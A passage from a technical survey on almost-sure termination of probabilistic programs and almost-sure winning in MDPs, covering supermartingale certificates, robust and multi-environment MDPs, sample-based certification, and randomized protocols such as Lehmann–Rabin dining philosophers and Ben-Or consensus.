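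### How hard the general question is

Outside such classes, no algorithm decides almost-sure termination. In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) measure how undecidable it is by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to define it when the rest of the definition is computable.

| Property | On one given input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary program stops | there is | for every, there is |
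| a random program stops almost surely | for every, there is | for every, there is |
| a random program stops in finite expected time | there is, for every | for every, there is, for every |

A random program stops almost surely if, *for every* ε > 0, *there is* a number of steps within which it stops with probability at least 1 − ε. So checking whether a random program stops almost surely on one input is as hard as checking whether an ordinary program stops on every input. This puts almost-sure termination at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, like the value 1 problem.

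Almost-sure termination stays at this level when open choices are added, provided that each choice has finitely many options. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) shows that these choices make finite expected termination time far harder. No formula, however long, can define it using "for every" and "there is" only over numbers.

### Proof rules that use arithmetic

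Although no algorithm can answer the general question, a person or a program can still prove that a particular program terminates almost surely. Such a proof usually rests on a certificate, a function that gives each state a number and meets conditions that one can check step by step. McIver and colleagues ask for a function $V$ that is zero when the program has stopped, positive otherwise, and satisfies two conditions:

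- A step never increases $V$ on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.
- From a state with $V = v$, a step lowers $V$ by at least $d(v)$ with probability at least $q(v)$, where $d$ and $q$ are positive and never increase as $v$ grows.

While $V$ stays at or below a fixed high value $H$, every step lowers it by at least $d(H)$ with probability at least $q(H)$. The block argument therefore applies, and the program almost surely either stops or pushes $V$ above $H$. Because $V$ does not rise on average, the chance of exceeding $H$ is at most the starting value of $V$ divided by $H$. This bound tends to zero as $H$ grows, so these conditions are enough to ensure that the program stops with probability one.

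For the walk with $p = \tfrac12$, the counter serves as $V$. At $p = \tfrac23$ the counter rises by ⅓ per step on average, so it no longer qualifies. McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, consider a function that stays level on average, $V(k) = 2 - 1/2^{k-1}$. It never reaches 2, and its downward steps shrink towards zero as it approaches 2, so no positive value of $d(2)$ is small enough, and the rule rightly does not apply. $V$ starts at 1 and ends at 0 in runs that stop, while it approaches 2 in runs that escape. Its average stays at 1, so half of the runs escape, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

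The rule also covers a walk whose odds always favour moving away from the goal. From $k$, the counter falls with probability $k/(2k+1)$ and rises with probability $(k+1)/(2k+1)$. The chance of a rise is ⅔ at 1, as in the failing walk, and ⅗ at 2, and approaches ½ without reaching it. Let $V(k) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. A fall lowers $V$ by $1/k$ and a rise increases it by $1/(k+1)$, so the average gain and the average loss are both $1/(2k+1)$. Since $V$ grows without limit, its downward steps have a positive minimum size below any given height, so the rule applies and the walk reaches 0 with probability one.

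McIver and colleagues suspected that some programs that terminate almost surely have no such certificate. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved that all of them have one when every choice and every random draw has finitely many outcomes. They also propose a rule that uses one function to measure the distance to termination and a separate supermartingale to show that the program is unlikely to stray far.

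To construct the supermartingale, they first number the states. If the program terminates almost surely, the chance of ever reaching a state numbered $n$ or higher tends to zero as $n$ grows. They pick thresholds $n_1, n_2, \dots$ so far apart that, from each of the first $j$ states, the chance of reaching a state numbered $n_j$ or higher is at most $1/2^j$. The supermartingale's value at a state is the sum of these chances over all thresholds. It is finite everywhere and grows without limit along the list of states.

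Their worked example, the two-dimensional walk, contains an error. They use $V = \sqrt{\ln(1+r)}$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and state that $V$ never rises on average. But at $(1,1)$, $V$ is about 0.939 and its average over the four neighbouring points is about 0.958. The condition does hold far from the origin. Replacing $V$ with the classical potential kernel fixes the example, because the kernel grows without limit and, everywhere except at the origin, equals its average over the four neighbouring points.

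Recent research extends these rules and explores ways to apply them. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes finding a certificate as the main practical difficulty, since a rule specifies only the conditions a certificate must meet. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends a complete rule for termination to goals about what happens infinitely often, and the resulting rule is complete when such a goal must hold with probability one. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) gives sound and complete rules for almost-sure reachability in general Markov processes, along with rules that bound the expected time, and lets users certify a large model one procedure at a time. Two other 2026 papers concern programs in other forms. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)* uses types, the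 labels that a programming language attaches to its expressions, and *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* uses random walks to prove that a system does not terminate almost surely.

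## When the possible outcomes are uncertain

In a finite model, whether the agent can win almost surely depends on which probabilities are zero, not on the exact values of the others. A designer who estimates probabilities from data may not know which are zero, because an outcome that never occurred in a thousand trials may be impossible or merely rare. The designer may instead have a range for each probability, a list of candidate models, or only the running system to experiment on.

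### An opponent who chooses the odds

A robust MDP gives each action a set of candidate probability distributions instead of a single one. After the agent picks an action, an opponent who knows the history picks one of these distributions, and the next state is drawn at random from it. A policy wins almost surely if it reaches the goal with probability one against every opponent.

If every set contains only one distribution, the model is an ordinary MDP. If every set contains all distributions on the action's support, the opponent can put all the probability on one outcome, and the agent wins from exactly the states where it has a worst-case plan. Most robust MDPs lie between these extremes.

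Suppose that the opponent chooses the probability that a push opens the jammed door, and may change it before every push.

| Range for the probability | What the opponent can do | Result of "always push" |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.3, both included | choose 0.01 every time | the robot gets in with probability one, after 100 pushes on average |
| from 0 to 0.3, both included | choose 0 every time | the robot never gets in |
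| above 0, up to 0.3 | choose 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on | the robot gets in with probability at most 0.2 |

In the last row, as in the first, every push has a positive chance of success, but the chances add up to only 0.2. The opponent can make the robot's chance of success as small as it likes, though never zero, by starting with a smaller number.

In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) exclude such cases by assuming that each set of distributions contains its limits. If every distribution in such a set gives some group of states a positive probability, then these probabilities have a minimum above zero. This minimum replaces the smallest transition probability in the proof for finite models.

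Their algorithm relies on a test. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of candidate distributions for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\delta(B)$ be the probability that distribution $\delta$ gives to a set $B$ of states. The state $s$ passes the test for $B$ if

$$\text{some action } a \text{ has } \delta(B) > 0 \text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

The agent can then give $B$ a positive chance of coming next, whatever the opponent picks. The door passes the test for the room if the range starts at 0.01, and fails it if the range starts at 0. The algorithm then works by removal:

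1. Start with the targets and keep adding every state that passes the test for the set collected so far. From any state that never joins, the opponent can keep the agent away from the targets forever.
2. Start with those losing states and keep adding every state in which, for each action, the opponent has a distribution that may lead into the set collected so far.
3. Remove all states collected in step 2, and every action that could lead to one of them under some candidate distribution. If there were any such states, go back to step 1.

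When each action has only one possible distribution, this is the almost-sure algorithm for MDPs with its usual shortcut. The agent wins from the remaining states because the block argument holds against every opponent. Asadi and colleagues also prove that a single deterministic memoryless policy wins from all these states, and that limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide.

In the running example, the agent moves along a chain of three states. In each state it can gamble, which takes it either to the goal or one step further along the chain, and the step after the last state is a dead end. The opponent can set each probability anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.64. The agent can refuse to gamble in the first two states, but then it never reaches the goal. The algorithm removes the dead end and the last state in its first round, then the second state, then the first. An agent that gambles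 from the first state succeeds with probability at least 0.74, but the opponent cannot reduce the risk of failure to zero. So, as with fixed odds of ½, the agent cannot reach the goal almost surely from any of the three states.

A lower limit of zero doesn't always let the opponent block the goal. Suppose the door opens with probability between 0 and 0.3 and stays shut with probability between 0.7 and 0.95. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the door opens with probability at least 0.05 and the robot wins almost surely. When linear inequalities describe the set of possible probabilities, as they do here, a program can carry out the test by checking whether the inequalities have a solution in which $B$ has probability zero.

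The exact probabilities can matter again when the designer has an estimate and a margin of error. Suppose the opponent may change the estimated distribution as long as the absolute changes add up to at most 0.3. If a door opens with an estimated probability of 0.2, the opponent has to move 0.2 from one outcome to the other to keep it shut, a total change of 0.4, which exceeds the limit. If the estimate is 0.1, the total change is only 0.2. The robot therefore wins almost surely at the first door, but the opponent can keep it out of the second forever, although the two estimated models have the same graph.

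An error margin can also introduce outcomes that the estimate lacks. If the total change may be 0.1, the opponent can move 0.05 from "opens" to "wedged for good", which cuts the success probability of "always push" from 1 to 0.75. Asadi and colleagues note that when the opponent can add outcomes freely, it can give any set of states a positive probability. A single dead end anywhere in the model then makes almost-sure winning impossible from nearly every state. They also consider a common variant in which the opponent may use only outcomes that the estimate already contains. This weakens the opponent, but the designer must again know in advance which outcomes are impossible.

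The algorithm applies the test at most about $n^3$ times in a model with $n$ states. Asadi and colleagues ran it on grid worlds and standard benchmarks with a 60-second limit, and it solved 426 of 432 problems. An earlier method, which translates the problem into an exponentially larger game and cannot handle one of the three types of error margin, solved 81. On those 81, the new algorithm averaged about 0.1 seconds and the earlier method about 6.

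### One policy for several candidate models

Often the odds are unknown but fixed. If each push opens the door with the same positive probability, "always push" wins almost surely whatever that probability is, even though an opponent who could vary it would beat the robot. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2018) argue that guarantees against an opponent who chooses new odds at each step are too pessimistic, because they ignore what the agent could learn from the history.

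Their alternative, the multiple-environment MDP, is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them describes the real system throughout, but the agent doesn't know which, so it needs one policy that works in every MDP on the list. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment guideline that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. The doctor can still adjust the treatment to how the patient responds.

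Each candidate model can have a winning policy even when no single policy wins in all of them. Suppose that in one model the left corridor leads to the room and the right one to a pit, and in another model the two are swapped. The robot could win if it knew which model was correct, but without further information, whichever corridor it picks leads to the pit in one of the models.

The agent may be able to find out which model is the true one. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example in which the agent has to name the true model out of three and can first ask two questions. Both answers are "switch" in the first model, only the second answer is "switch" in the second model, and neither is in the third. The agent wins by asking both questions and then naming the model. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs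 with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with chance. Someone has removed one card from a deck of 52, and the agent has one guess at which. Before guessing, it may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes. If it keeps looking until it has seen 51 different cards, it guesses correctly with probability one, after about 230 looks on average. This plan does not work in the worst case, because the same card might come up every time.

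Seeing a card proves that it is not the missing one, and the agent never forgets this. In general, if the agent observes a transition that is impossible in one of the candidates, it can rule out that candidate for good, so the set of remaining candidates never grows. In a POMDP, by contrast, the belief support can grow again after it has shrunk.

Van der Vegt and colleagues use this to save memory. Their algorithm first finds the winning states for the smaller sets of candidates the agent might be left with, and treats arriving in one of those states as reaching the goal. Each level of recursion has at least one fewer candidate, so the recursion is never deeper than the number of candidates. The algorithm therefore needs only polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial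 memory.

The hardness proof translates each logical formula into a list of models, one for each clause. As the agent moves through the states, it sets some of the formula's variables and chance sets the others. The agent reaches the goal in a model if that model's clause is true. It doesn't know which clause counts, so it has to make all of them true, however the random choices turn out.

The policy itself may need exponential memory. Another of their examples has $2n$ candidates in $n$ pairs. A first phase of $n$ steps rules out one candidate from each pair, and the agent then has $n$ guesses to find the true one. It must remember which candidate is left in every pair, and there are $2^n$ possibilities. With 30 pairs, the model has 120 states and the policy needs more than a billion internal modes.

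### When the numbers carry information

Now suppose that someone has added a duplicate of one card to the deck instead of removing one, and the agent has to guess which card appears twice. Any of the 52 cards can be on top in every candidate model, so no observation rules a candidate out. But the duplicated card comes up with probability 2/53 and each other card with probability 1/53, so an agent that looks many times and then guesses the most frequent card is right with a probability close to one. The probability never equals one, because any finite sequence of cards is possible in every model. In the terms of Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

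A coin shows how the effort depends on the numbers. Suppose the robot can toss a coin before it chooses between the two corridors. In one model the coin shows heads with probability 0.6 and in the other with probability 0.4. If $\eta$ is the difference between the two probabilities, the bound that Chatterjee and colleagues use guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$N = \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta^2}$$

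tosses. For an error of 1%, that is 231 tosses. For coins with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 it is 23,026. If the coin is the same in both models, tossing it is useless and the robot cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of success. The best guarantee thus jumps from ½ to nearly 1 as soon as the coins differ at all, although the graphs of the models remain the same.

The exact probabilities never help with almost-sure winning. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if two candidates have the same supports, a finite-memory policy that wins almost surely in one also does so in the other, so a program can drop one of them from the list. This follows from the finite-model theorem, because the policy produces Markov chains with the same graph in both.

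An agent can also learn from something that fails to happen. Suppose the door is jammed in one model and locked in the other, and a chute next to it leads to the room if the door is locked and to a pit if it is jammed. A robot that pushes up to 21 times, then takes the chute if the door is still closed, always gets in if the door is locked and fails with probability $0.8^{21}$, or about 0.009, if it is jammed. More pushes reduce the probability of failure, but never to zero.

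Chatterjee and colleagues also give an example of this kind, and their algorithm for limit-sure winning uses both ways of learning. It looks for parts of the model where, under at least one candidate, the agent can stay as long as it likes. If another candidate would give different frequencies there, or would eventually push the agent out, a long enough stay separates the two candidates with a small risk of error. Each separation leaves fewer candidates, so the algorithm can again work recursively.

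The resulting complexity lies well below that of POMDPs.

| Question | One model | A fixed number of candidates | Any number of candidates | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost-sure reachability | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| limit-sure reachability | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Raskin and Sankur had proved the polynomial bounds for two candidate environments. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extended the results for almost-sure winning to Rabin conditions. The corresponding question for POMDPs with Rabin conditions is undecidable.

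### Certifying a policy from samples

All of this assumes that the true model is on the list. A designer without a list can still run the system and collect samples of its behavior. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (October 2026) examines whether such samples can show that a given memoryless policy wins almost surely in a finite MDP. Successful test runs alone don't settle this, because a run that hasn't yet reached the goal may be slow or stuck.

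The paper therefore looks for a certificate called a ranking supermartingale. It is a function $V$ that assigns every state a number of at least zero and falls on average by at least a fixed amount $c > 0$ at every step before the target. If $P$ gives the transition probabilities under the policy, then in every non-target state $s$

$$V(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,V(s') + c.$$

At each step before the target, $V$ falls by at least $c$ on average, and it cannot fall below zero. The expected number of steps to the target is therefore at most $V(s)/c$, which is finite, so the agent reaches the target with probability one. For "always push", let $V$ be 5 at the door and 0 in the room. After a push, the average value is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so $V$ falls by 1 on average.

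In a finite model, a ranking supermartingale $V$ exists exactly when the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state. The expected number of remaining steps is then one such function, since each step reduces it by 1 on average. This equivalence can fail in infinite models. The unbiased random walk reaches its target almost surely but has no ranking supermartingale, because its expected time to get there is infinite. The more general rules for programs cover the walk because they don't require $V$ to fall by a fixed amount.

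Checking the inequality is simple arithmetic if $P$ is known. If it isn't, a rare transition can defeat the check. Suppose that a push opens the door with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that $N$ pushes all fail is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so to see the door open at least once with probability $1-\delta$, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

pushes. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2,995 pushes for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and about 3 million for one in a million.

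Until the door opens, the results look exactly like those of a locked door, for which no certificate exists. Suppose a tester's sample budget depends only on the number of states and actions and on the permitted error. The model of the door has two states and one action whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so the budget is the same for all doors. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the budget runs out before the door opens with probability close to 1. The tester must then give the same verdict as for a locked door, and that verdict is wrong for one of the two doors. A larger budget of this kind fails in the same way for a smaller $\varepsilon$.

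The paper also claims that no such budget is enough to find a certificate when one exists. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that a learner must see the rare transition before it can produce a correct certificate. In the door example, a learner can guess $V = 1$ at the door and $V = 0$ in the room without taking any samples, and this guess is correct for every positive $\varepsilon$.

The claim itself is correct, as a slightly larger model shows. The system starts in $a$ or $b$ with probability ½ each and almost always stays where it is. In one version, it moves with small probability from $b$ to $a$ and from $a$ to the target, so a certificate needs $V(b) > V(a)$. The other version swaps $a$ and $b$, so a certificate needs $V(a) > V(b)$. The learner cannot tell the versions apart before the first rare move, and no function is a certificate for both.

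### A known lower bound on the positive probabilities

The obstacle disappears if the designer knows a lower bound $p_{\min} > 0$ on the positive transition probabilities. A long series of failures is then evidence that success is impossible. If $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and the door has stayed shut for 2,995 pushes, the tester can declare it locked with an error probability of at most 5%.

The paper uses this assumption to construct a certificate for any policy that reaches the target almost surely from every state. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from samples and computes $V$, the expected number of remaining steps in the estimated model. In that model, $V$ falls by exactly 1 per step on average. The average decrease may be smaller in the real system because the estimates contain errors, but it is at least $1 - \beta\eta$, where $\eta$ is the sum of all the errors and $\beta$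 is the largest value of $V$. The certificate is therefore valid if $\eta < 1/\beta$.

The learner needs to know in advance how accurate its estimates must be. Since $\beta$ is the longest expected wait in the estimated model, it is at most $D/m^D$ by the earlier bound, where $D$ is the greatest distance to the target and $m$ is now $p_{\min}/2$, to allow for errors in the estimates. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $D = 5$, the bound is 16 million, so the errors must add up to less than one part in 16 million. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with $D$, and the paper leaves open whether a better method could avoid this.

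In practice, much rougher estimates may be enough. The researchers slightly altered the probabilities in seven small models, and each model's original certificate remained valid, although the condition $\eta < 1/\beta$ failed in three. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised $\beta$ to 10,667, which made the guaranteed change per step useless, but $V$ still fell by at least 0.958 at every step. The tests show that the condition is stricter than necessary, but not how many samples a learner would need, because the researchers set the errors by hand.

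### Guessing the lower bound

A designer may not know the probability of the rarest transition. Palasamudram and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that does not require this probability. It searches for the policy with the highest chance of reaching the goal, and that policy wins almost surely if any policy does.

The learner works in stages. In stage $k$ it assumes that every positive transition probability is at least $1/2^k$, runs the system many times and computes the best policy for the model it has built up. It treats a group of states as a trap if it has found no exit after trying every action there often enough that an exit of probability $1/2^k$ would very likely have shown up.

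This conclusion may be wrong in early stages. Suppose the learner accepts a 5% risk of missing an exit, and each push opens the door with probability 1/1000. In stage 3 the learner assumes a bound of 1/8 and gives up on the door after 23 failed pushes. From stage 10 on, the assumed bound is at most 1/1024, which is below the true probability, and the learner pushes more than 3,000 times before giving up.

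The proof that the method works has three steps:

- Once the assumed bound is low enough, the policy from stage $k$ is within $1/2^k$ of the best possible chance of success, except with probability at most $1/2^k$.
- A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best chance of success and the next best. When $1/2^k$ falls below this gap, a policy that close to the best must itself be one of the best.
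- The error probabilities of all stages have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result about such sums, the learner therefore makes only finitely many errors, with probability one.

So with probability one there is a stage after which every policy the learner produces is optimal. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the smallest probability and the gap, which are both unknown. The gap can be tiny. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap of about $10^{-58}$, which $1/2^k$ reaches only at stage 193.

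Learning was much faster in their experiments. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy typically settled at the optimal success probability by stage 2. In a benchmark based on the dining philosophers, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the upper and lower bounds on that probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the learner used an optimal policy for some fourteen stages without enough evidence to show that it was optimal.

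## Choosing between the two guarantees, and combining them

A designer who settles for almost-sure winning gives up the guarantee that every path succeeds. The best reason to do so is that some tasks have no plan that succeeds in the worst case, but a random procedure completes them with probability one. Pnueli and Zuck (1993), in *Probabilistic verification*, give this as one of two reasons programmers use randomness; the other is efficiency.

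### Philosophers who toss coins

In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. The philosophers stand for computer processes and the chopsticks for the resources they share. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, ask whether the philosophers can make sure that somebody eats if they all run the same program, start in the same state and communicate only through what they share with their neighbours. A possibly hostile scheduler decides who acts next.

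With a deterministic program the answer is no. The scheduler can repeatedly let each philosopher take one action in turn. The philosophers start in the same state and follow the same program, so they are all in the same state after every round. If one were eating at the end of a round, all would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick. For example, under the rule "take the left chopstick, then wait for the right one", each philosopher takes the left chopstick and waits forever for the right one.

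Lehmann and Rabin's program adds a coin:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the chopstick on that side is free, and pick it up.
3. If the other chopstick is also free, pick it up and eat. Otherwise put the first one down and go back to step 1.

Under the same scheduler, there is still a run in which no one eats. All the philosophers toss "left", pick up their left chopsticks, find the right ones gone, put the left ones down, and then all toss the same side again, without end. With five philosophers, all the coins agree with probability 1/16. They agree ten times in a row with probability below one in a trillion, and forever with probability zero.

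A cleverer scheduler can aim for other bad runs because it sees the result of every past toss, but it does not see future tosses and must let every philosopher act infinitely often. Lehmann and Rabin consider pairs of neighbours in which the left one has drawn "left" and the right one "right". The chopstick between them is the second choice of both, so the first to reach for it has a good chance of eating. If all eating stopped, such pairs would keep arising with probability one, and each would lead to a meal with probability at least one half. Runs in which all eating stops therefore have total probability zero, whatever the scheduler does.

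A case study for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic systems, models this protocol as an MDP. The scheduler makes the choices, so the protocol is correct if *every* policy leads to a meal with probability one.

The program guarantees only that somebody eats. Some schedulers starve all but one of the philosophers with probability one. Lehmann and Rabin therefore give a "courteous" version, in which a philosopher doesn't pick up a chopstick shared with a hungry neighbour if he ate more recently than that neighbour. Every hungry philosopher then eventually eats with probability one.

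Randomness does not help with every task of this kind. Hart and colleagues showed that no fully symmetric random protocol can share a resource without locking a process out. They also studied how many values a shared variable needs for processes to share a resource without lockout, and found lower bounds for random protocols similar to those for deterministic ones. The first result seems not to apply to the courteous philosophers because they can tell left from right, so a chopstick can record which of its two users ate last.

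### Agreement when a computer may crash

The philosophers' task is impossible for deterministic programs only because the philosophers are identical. Consensus is impossible for deterministic programs even when the computers are not identical. In this task, several computers each start with the value 0 or 1, exchange messages, and must all settle on one value. If they all start with the same value, they must choose it. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take arbitrarily long, so no computer can tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.

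Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol guarantees a decision if even one computer may crash. Call a situation open if both decisions are still possible. Any protocol that always reached a decision would have an open starting situation. From any open situation, and for any waiting message, the scheduler could then bring about another open situation in which that message has arrived. By repeating this for each message in order, the scheduler could prevent a decision forever while delivering every message and keeping every computer running. The three authors suggest that a protocol might be required to decide only with probability 1. Their proof does not rule this out, because runs without a decision may still exist but have total probability zero, as the survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous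 Consensus* explains.

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gives such a protocol. It works for $n$ computers of which at most $t$ crash, where $t$ is less than half of $n$. In each round, every computer does the following:

1. Send your value to everyone and wait for $n-t$ reports.
2. If more than $n/2$ reports agree on a value, propose that value to everyone. Otherwise send a blank proposal. Wait for $n-t$ proposals.
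3. If more than $t$ of them name a value, decide on it. If at least one does, adopt that value for the next round. If none does, toss a fair coin for a new value.

Two computers never propose different values in the same round, because any two majorities overlap, so no run contains two different decisions. The bad runs are the ones where the scheduler keeps showing the computers divided reports and the coins keep dividing the computers again, forever.

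Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, gave the first full proof that these runs have probability zero against a scheduler that sees everything that has happened. They group the rounds into pairs. Whatever the scheduler does, each coin toss has a favourable result, and if every toss in a pair is favourable, the computers end up with the same value and then decide. A pair contains at most $2n$ tosses, so all of them are favourable with probability at least $2^{-2n}$. For three computers this is 1/64, and the chance that no pair in a thousand has all its tosses favourable is at most $(63/64)^{1000}$, about one in seven million. The block argument for finite models works the same way. This model has infinitely many states, since the round numbers grow, but the bound of $2^{-2n}$ holds in all of them.

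An algorithm that terminates with probability one can still take a long time. For 20 computers, the same bound allows an average of up to $2^{40}$ pairs of rounds, about a trillion. Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, but proves that it stays constant if the number of faulty computers grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

### When to plan for the worst case

Lehmann and Rabin argue that a guarantee about endless runs is useful because a real system performs many millions of actions in its lifetime, so a philosopher can tolerate some failures. That reasoning fails when there is a deadline. Coan and Lundelius study databases that must all install a change or all discard it. Their randomized protocol, based on Ben-Or's, needs only a small constant number of rounds on average. But they show that no protocol in their model finishes within a bounded expected number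 of clock ticks, because a round can last arbitrarily long. If the result must arrive by a fixed time without fail, only a worst-case plan is enough, since probability one and certainty are the same once there is a step limit.

The worst-case standard is also the right one for events that somebody may control, or whose causes the designer doesn't know. Both protocols treat only the computers' own coins as chance and leave everything else to an opponent. Lehmann and Rabin defend this as a principle of design, "to assume that the worst is certain", because the scheduler's behaviour results from complex relations that they have not studied. Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, instead put the randomness in the environment by assuming a "fair" scheduler. They show that consensus with probability 1 is then possible exactly when more than half of the computers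 work correctly. Their assumption is harder to justify than the one behind Ben-Or's protocol, since a designer can test the coins but usually can't control the network.

Repeated attempts may also not be independent. Suppose engineers push once on each of many jammed doors, and one door in five opens. This could happen if every push worked with probability 0.2, or if a fifth of the doors opened on the first push and the rest were locked for good. "Always push" wins almost surely in the first case but only with probability 0.2 in the second. Pushing again on the doors that stayed shut would distinguish the cases, since about a fifth of them would open in the first case and none in the second.

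Full independence isn't necessary. It is enough that, after any series of failures, the next attempt still succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability. But a small doubt about this can matter a great deal. Suppose one door in a hundred is locked, and each push on any other door works with probability 0.2. After 21 failed pushes, the door is more likely to be locked than not:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.8^{21}} \approx 0.52.$$

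At this point, a model that omits locked doors still gives success with probability one, but a robot with another way into the room should already be taking that route.

Aguilera and Toueg found a subtler failure of independence. In Ben-Or's protocol, computers toss separate coins in each round and often get different results. Replacing these with one shared coin per round lets a scheduler prevent any decision with probability at least one half, if at least a third of the computers may crash. Take three computers, one of which may crash, and suppose the first round has ended as the scheduler needs. In each later round, the scheduler holds one computer back until another has tossed the shared coin. It then makes the delayed computer enter the round with the opposite value, which gives that value a majority. The scheduler can now make each computer finish the round with either value, by choosing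 whether that computer sees a proposal, and so keep them divided. With separate coins, the scheduler learns nothing about the other results from seeing one.

### Whether probability one avoids choosing a threshold

In their work on qualitative logics, Chatterjee and colleagues object to probability thresholds below one because a designer would have to justify them by analysing how much failure the finished system can tolerate, which is generally difficult. They say this is why researchers often judge randomised distributed algorithms by what happens with probability one.

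The argument works well for Ben-Or's protocol. The coins are the only source of chance, and an unlucky round just leads to another round. Any threshold below one would be arbitrary, because the probability of termination exceeds it if the protocol runs long enough.

The argument is weaker for physical systems, which can break. A power supply that may fail permanently, however rarely, rules out almost-sure winning just as the rare wedging of the door did. To get a positive answer, an engineer has to leave the power failure out of the model, which means judging its probability negligible. That judgement is still a choice of threshold, but readers of the result may overlook it because it is now a modelling assumption. Worst-case plans have the same weakness, since they also depend on which outcomes the model includes.

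Without a worst-case plan, a user with a deadline still has to choose a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend answering the probability-one question before numerical analysis, since it takes less computation and leaves fewer states to analyze. This step removes policies that can get stuck forever, and the designer can then compare the rest by how long they take.

### Worst-case plans with a low average cost

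If several worst-case plans exist, the probabilities can help to choose among them. Pereira, de Barros and Cozman, in *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, describe a small problem in which one action reaches the goal in a single step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. A standard planner that maximises discounted reward chooses this action. A worst-case planner finds six plans that need at most four steps but does not rank them, although one always takes four steps and another may finish in two.

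Their own planner works backwards from the goal, like the worst-case algorithm. If several actions would let it add a state to the plan in the same round, it keeps the one with the best expected value. The resulting plan has the shortest possible worst case and, among such plans, the best average.

This average is discounted, so it can rank plans differently from the expected number of steps. Suppose one plan finishes in two steps with probability 0.9 and in three otherwise. Another finishes in one step with probability 0.44 and in three otherwise. The first takes 2.10 steps on average and the second 2.12, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the second scores higher, at 0.804 against 0.802.

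Putting the shortest worst case first can also be expensive. Suppose the jammed door opens with probability 0.2 on each push, and the route by lift always takes ten steps. The planner sends the robot to the lift at once, because ten steps is the best worst case. If the designer allows thirty steps, the robot can push up to twenty times and then take the lift. Every path still gets in, and the average is

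$$\frac{1-0.8^{20}}{0.2} + 10 \times 0.8^{20} \approx 5.06$$

steps. "Always push" takes 5 steps on average, so a firm limit of thirty steps costs the robot only about 0.06 of a step.

To find the best plan within such a limit, a program can add the number of remaining steps to the state. It then allows only actions that still let the agent guarantee reaching the goal in time, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. This number decreases with every step, so the enlarged model has no cycles before the limit, and one backward pass is enough.

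### One requirement on every path, another with probability one

The two standards can also apply to different requirements. For example, Ben-Or's computers make no conflicting decisions on any run, and they reach a decision with probability one. This combination needs no new theory, since a policy that avoids conflicting decisions with probability one avoids them on every path. Combining the standards is more complicated when the requirement for every path concerns the endless future, such as returning to a charger again and again.

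Researchers express such requirements as parity conditions. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a path meets the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often along it is even. In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) look for a policy that meets one parity condition on every path and another with probability one.

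In their opening example, the agent in state $a$ can choose $b$ or $d$. From $b$, chance takes it to $c$ half the time. One can think of $c$ as a charging point that is free half the time, and of $d$ as an emergency generator. In effect, the first condition is that the agent visits $c$ or $d$ infinitely often, and the second is that it visits $d$ only finitely often. Their policy works in rounds. In round $i$, starting from $i=1$:

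1. Choose $b$ often enough that the agent reaches $c$ with probability greater than $1 - 2^{-i}$. Choosing it $i+1$ times is enough.
2. If the agent has not reached $c$ in this round, go to $d$ once.
3. Start round $i+1$.

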